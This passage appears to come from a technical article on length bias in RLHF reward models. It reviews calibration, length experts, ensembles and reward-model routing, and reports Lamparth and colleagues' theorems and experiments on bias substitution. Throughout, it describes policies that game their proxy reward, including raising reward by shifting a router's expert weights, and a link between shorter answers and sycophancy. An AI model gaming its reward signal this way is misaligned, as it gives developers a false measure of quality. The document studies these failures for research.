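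Lamparth and colleagues group ArmoRM's correction with other methods that remove a single feature from the reward, and they re-tested two of those methods. One is a calibration that Huang and colleagues published in 2025, which fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. This nearly removed the overall correlation between score and length, but not the correlation among answers to the same prompt. After calibration, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers to the same general request, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before. On maths problems, all five reward models favoured longer answers, and the preference grew in the four newer ones. When the calibrated models chose the best of several answers, the length-controlled win rate fell below its original level in two cases and rose in two others, and maths accuracy dropped by 3.6 points in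 one case. This calibration differs from ArmoRM's correction, but it has the same weakness as the correction in the invented example above.

### An expert that learns length and then leaves

A different approach gives length its own expert on purpose. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, train a main reward model together with a smaller one that is meant to learn only length. There is no router. The method, called a product of experts, multiplies the two experts' probabilities and rescales them. For a pair of answers, this amounts to adding their margins:

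P(preferred answer wins) = σ(main margin + length margin)

After training, the developers discard the length expert, and PPO uses only the main model's score.

Adding the length expert's margin to the main model's makes the main model learn most from pairs where length predicts the wrong answer. Suppose the main model's margin is still 0. Without the length expert, its gradient would be 0.50. With the length expert, the gradient is 0.12 if length correctly predicts the label with a margin of +2, and 0.88 if the shorter answer is better and the length margin is −2.

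Shen, Zheng and colleagues try to keep the second expert from learning much besides length. They give it 560 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for the main model, train it at a higher learning rate, and add random noise to its input to obscure the text. The table shows average output lengths on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and the rank correlation between score and length on a fixed test set. The lengths are probably in characters, because some exceed the 512-token limit.

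| Starting model | Length before PPO | After PPO, conventional reward | After PPO, main expert | Score–length correlation, conventional | Score–length correlation, main expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 513 | 689 | 586 | 0.179 | 0.135 |
| LLaMA | 468 | 503 | 485 | 0.263 | 0.242 |
| BLOOMZ | 502 | 513 | 507 | 0.387 | 0.235 |

With Alpaca, the method prevented 59% of the growth in length. Human judges, who compared only a limited number of samples, gave its answers a win rate of 57.5% against those of the policy trained on the conventional reward, counting ties as half a win. GPT-4 gave them 59.6%. The correlations on the fixed test set did not reliably predict how much the policies' answers would lengthen. BLOOMZ's conventional reward model had the strongest correlation, but its policy's answers grew by 11, while Alpaca's had the weakest and its policy's answers grew by 176.

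The discarded expert may well have learned more than length. In a test with BLOOMZ models of four sizes, its accuracy was always within one percentage point of the main expert's (66.7% versus 67.5% at the largest size, for instance). Either length predicts these labels almost as well as a full reward model does, or the noisy input still contained a good deal of meaning.

Training also constrains only the sum of the two experts' margins. If the labels justify a bonus of 0.3 points for a given amount of extra length and the length expert learns 0.5, the main expert can learn −0.2 to compensate. Removing the length expert then leaves a reward that penalizes length.

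This method has trouble with local biases too. In the invented preference data from the section on overfitting, the best length bonus was 1.39 for advice and 0.09 across all prompts. A length expert without access to the prompt can learn only a single bonus, close to 0.09, so the main model would still learn a bonus of about 1.30 on advice. A length expert with access to the prompt could absorb the local bonus, but it could also absorb judgments about quality that the developers want to keep.

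### Ensembles and averaged parameters

Other remedies are meant to make a reward model's flaws harder to exploit rather than to remove them. The simplest is a KL penalty. In a summarization test by Shen, Zheng and colleagues, summaries averaged 220 in length when PPO ran without the penalty and 51 when it ran with the penalty at β = 0.05. The policy with the penalty won 58% to 42% in comparisons judged by GPT-4. But the penalty restrains every change that the reward encourages, including improvements.

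An ensemble of reward models resembles a mixture with equal weights on every prompt, except that each member learns from all the data. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking, but *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that they don't eliminate it, because the members can share the same errors.

The length model from the section on exploitation shows why. Suppose four reward models give 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 points per standard deviation of length, and β is 0.1. The average score has a bonus of 0.4, so the policy's answers become 4 standard deviations longer, just as they would with a single typical member. Taking the lowest of the four scores reduces the shift only to about 3, and subtracting the standard deviation of the scores reduces it only to about 3.3, because the bonuses differ in size but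 all favor longer answers. If the bonuses were instead 0.4, −0.4, 0.1 and −0.1, all three methods would leave the average length unchanged.

Averaging the members' parameters gives a single network that takes no more compute to run than one member. With linear heads on a shared frozen network, the averaged head gives exactly the average of the heads' scores, so it has the same weakness as the ensemble. With whole networks, the merged network's score can differ from the average of the members' scores, as it can when Fu and Xue merge their experts. Neither parameter averaging nor ensembling removes a feature that every member rewards.

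More recent results don't show that combining more scores is generally better. For example, Fu and Xue's ensembles led to worse policies than their best merged models. Some of the strongest competitors to ensembles choose one reward model at a time instead of averaging scores.

### Choosing between reward models

*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of reward model as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a system must try several options while also using the best one it has found. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on commonsense and maths reasoning and compared their method with an ensemble that combined reward-model scores. Choosing one reward model raised average accuracy over three data sets by 2.67 percentage points relative to the ensemble and took about half as long. On open-ended requests, LASeR's answers won 72.69% of comparisons with the ensemble's.

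*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* presents BayesianRouter, which chooses a reward model for each pair of answers. It starts from existing preference data, keeps trying models whose usefulness is uncertain, and learns from online rewards during policy training. Wu and Lu report that BayesianRouter consistently beat single reward models, ensembles and other routers in repeated rounds of DPO.

These systems give one reward model full weight on each decision, so they concentrate as much as a router can. They still outperform ensembles, which is evidence that concentration isn't harmful in itself. But each candidate is a complete reward model trained separately, so routing doesn't leave it with too little training data, as it might for an expert inside a mixture.

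To choose well, the router also needs at least one good candidate reward model for each kind of input. If all the candidates reward length on advice prompts, the router can only pick the least biased one. Labels from people can reveal that a reward model is wrong, but feedback from the training process might lead the router to choose one that is easy to learn from, even if it is consistently biased.

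### When one bias replaces another

Most of these remedies have been tested on a fixed set of answers, called the audit distribution by Lamparth and colleagues, but a policy that trains on the corrected reward soon writes different answers. Lamparth and colleagues therefore judge a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether any harmful or irrelevant feature changed other than the one the correction targeted.

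| True quality | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect on these measures | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Other corrections give different results depending on which audit answers the developers used to calculate them. ArmoRM's λ values could have this problem, since they come from a single reference data set.

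The paper's main theorem is that no score computed only on the audit answers can distinguish successful mitigation, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection, even if the score uses the true quality of every audit answer. The proof constructs four cases that look identical in the audit but have different outcomes. In all four, the reward is the sum of three features, which we can think of as length, confidence and quality, and the correction removes length. The cases share the same audit answers and differ only in how the three features are correlated in the starting policy's answers.

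With normally distributed features, training shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Removing length from the reward therefore changes average confidence and average quality by −1/β times their respective correlations with length. The table uses β = 1 and sets one correlation to 0.25, since the proof gives only a range for it.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
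|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The labels can mislead in the second row. Length and confidence both fall and quality rises, which most developers would welcome, but the definitions count any change in another unwanted feature as contamination. The theorem doesn't depend on that definition. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5 and the audit scores would still be identical.

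The proof requires audit answers that come from somewhere other than the starting policy. If they come from that policy and β is known, researchers can weight each answer by e^(r/β) to estimate what the optimal policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy almost never produces, which is when reward hacking is most likely. Tests that only check rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but changes the optimal policy, and a length correction can easily change the spread of the scores.

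A second theorem is that measurements on the two trained policies are enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the outcome classes are defined as changes in those measurements. The hard part in practice is measuring true quality and knowing which other features to track.

### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues also produced a substitution in a real training run. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. The reward was the score from a conventional 8-billion-parameter model, minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. The table compares results with no penalty and with the 8-point penalty, each averaged over four runs.

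| | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The third row gives the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and sycophancy showed no clear change. Someone who checked only answer length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the penalty worked.

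Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes. It is less certain that the policy became less accurate because it had started using confidence to earn reward. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, and a model trained to be brief may lose accuracy because it leaves out the steps that lead it to the right answer. The paper's definition of harmful substitution requires both changes to occur but does not require one to explain the other.

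Length corrections in particular may well have such side effects. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it. Across 14,375 answers by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, the answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A reward that favours short answers could therefore favour sycophancy too, although this didn't clearly happen in the GRPO experiment.

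Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for reducing bias and found too little reported evidence to establish that any of them worked. The policy's true quality fell in at least one setting for five methods. Tests of another 12 found better policies but didn't track a stated set of other biases, and tests of the remaining 13 didn't measure the policy's true quality.

### Checking a routed reward model

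The paper's advice is to use the corrected reward for best-of-N selection or a short reinforcement-learning run, and to report changes in at least length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating this with at least two starting policies from different model families, because the theorem shows that the starting policy alone can change the outcome. Each starting policy needs one run with the original reward and one with the corrected reward, so the smallest test has four optimized policies.

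For a mixture, the same runs can also show which experts' scores the policies have learned to raise. In a prompt-gated model, researchers would score answers to the same prompts before and after training and record each expert's routing weight times its score. Using the uncorrected expert scores for both policies keeps the numbers comparable. The next table uses invented figures to show what a substitution might look like for one starting policy.

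| Change during policy training | Original reward | Length-corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted score from expert A, which favours length | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| Weighted score from expert B | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Weighted score from expert C | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Answer length, in standard deviations | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Quality, as rated by people | +0.2 | 0.0 |

The correction has stopped the growth in length, but the policy now gets most of its reward from expert B, and people don't find the answers any better. The next step would be to read the answers that expert B scores highly and check them for unwarranted confidence or agreement. The figures should also be broken down by type of prompt, since a large change on advice prompts can disappear in an average over all prompts.

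If the router reads the answer, the policy can also gain by changing the route. For experts with their own scores, researchers can split the change in each weighted score into two parts:

old weight × change in score + change in weight × new score

In the earlier example where expert B scored every answer 0.8 points higher than expert A, training raised expert B's average weight from 2.3% to 98.6%. This change in weight caused the entire 0.77-point rise in the proxy reward. The load on each expert therefore needs to be measured again on the trained policy's answers.

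A token-routed model has no separate expert scores to split, but researchers can still record each expert's load in every layer before and after policy training. They can then rescore the new answers with each layer's routing weights fixed at their averages from before policy training. If most of the policy's gain in proxy reward disappears, and people's ratings of the answers show no improvement, the router is a likely cause of the gain. However, the network was not trained with fixed routing weights, so its scores in this test may be less reliable.
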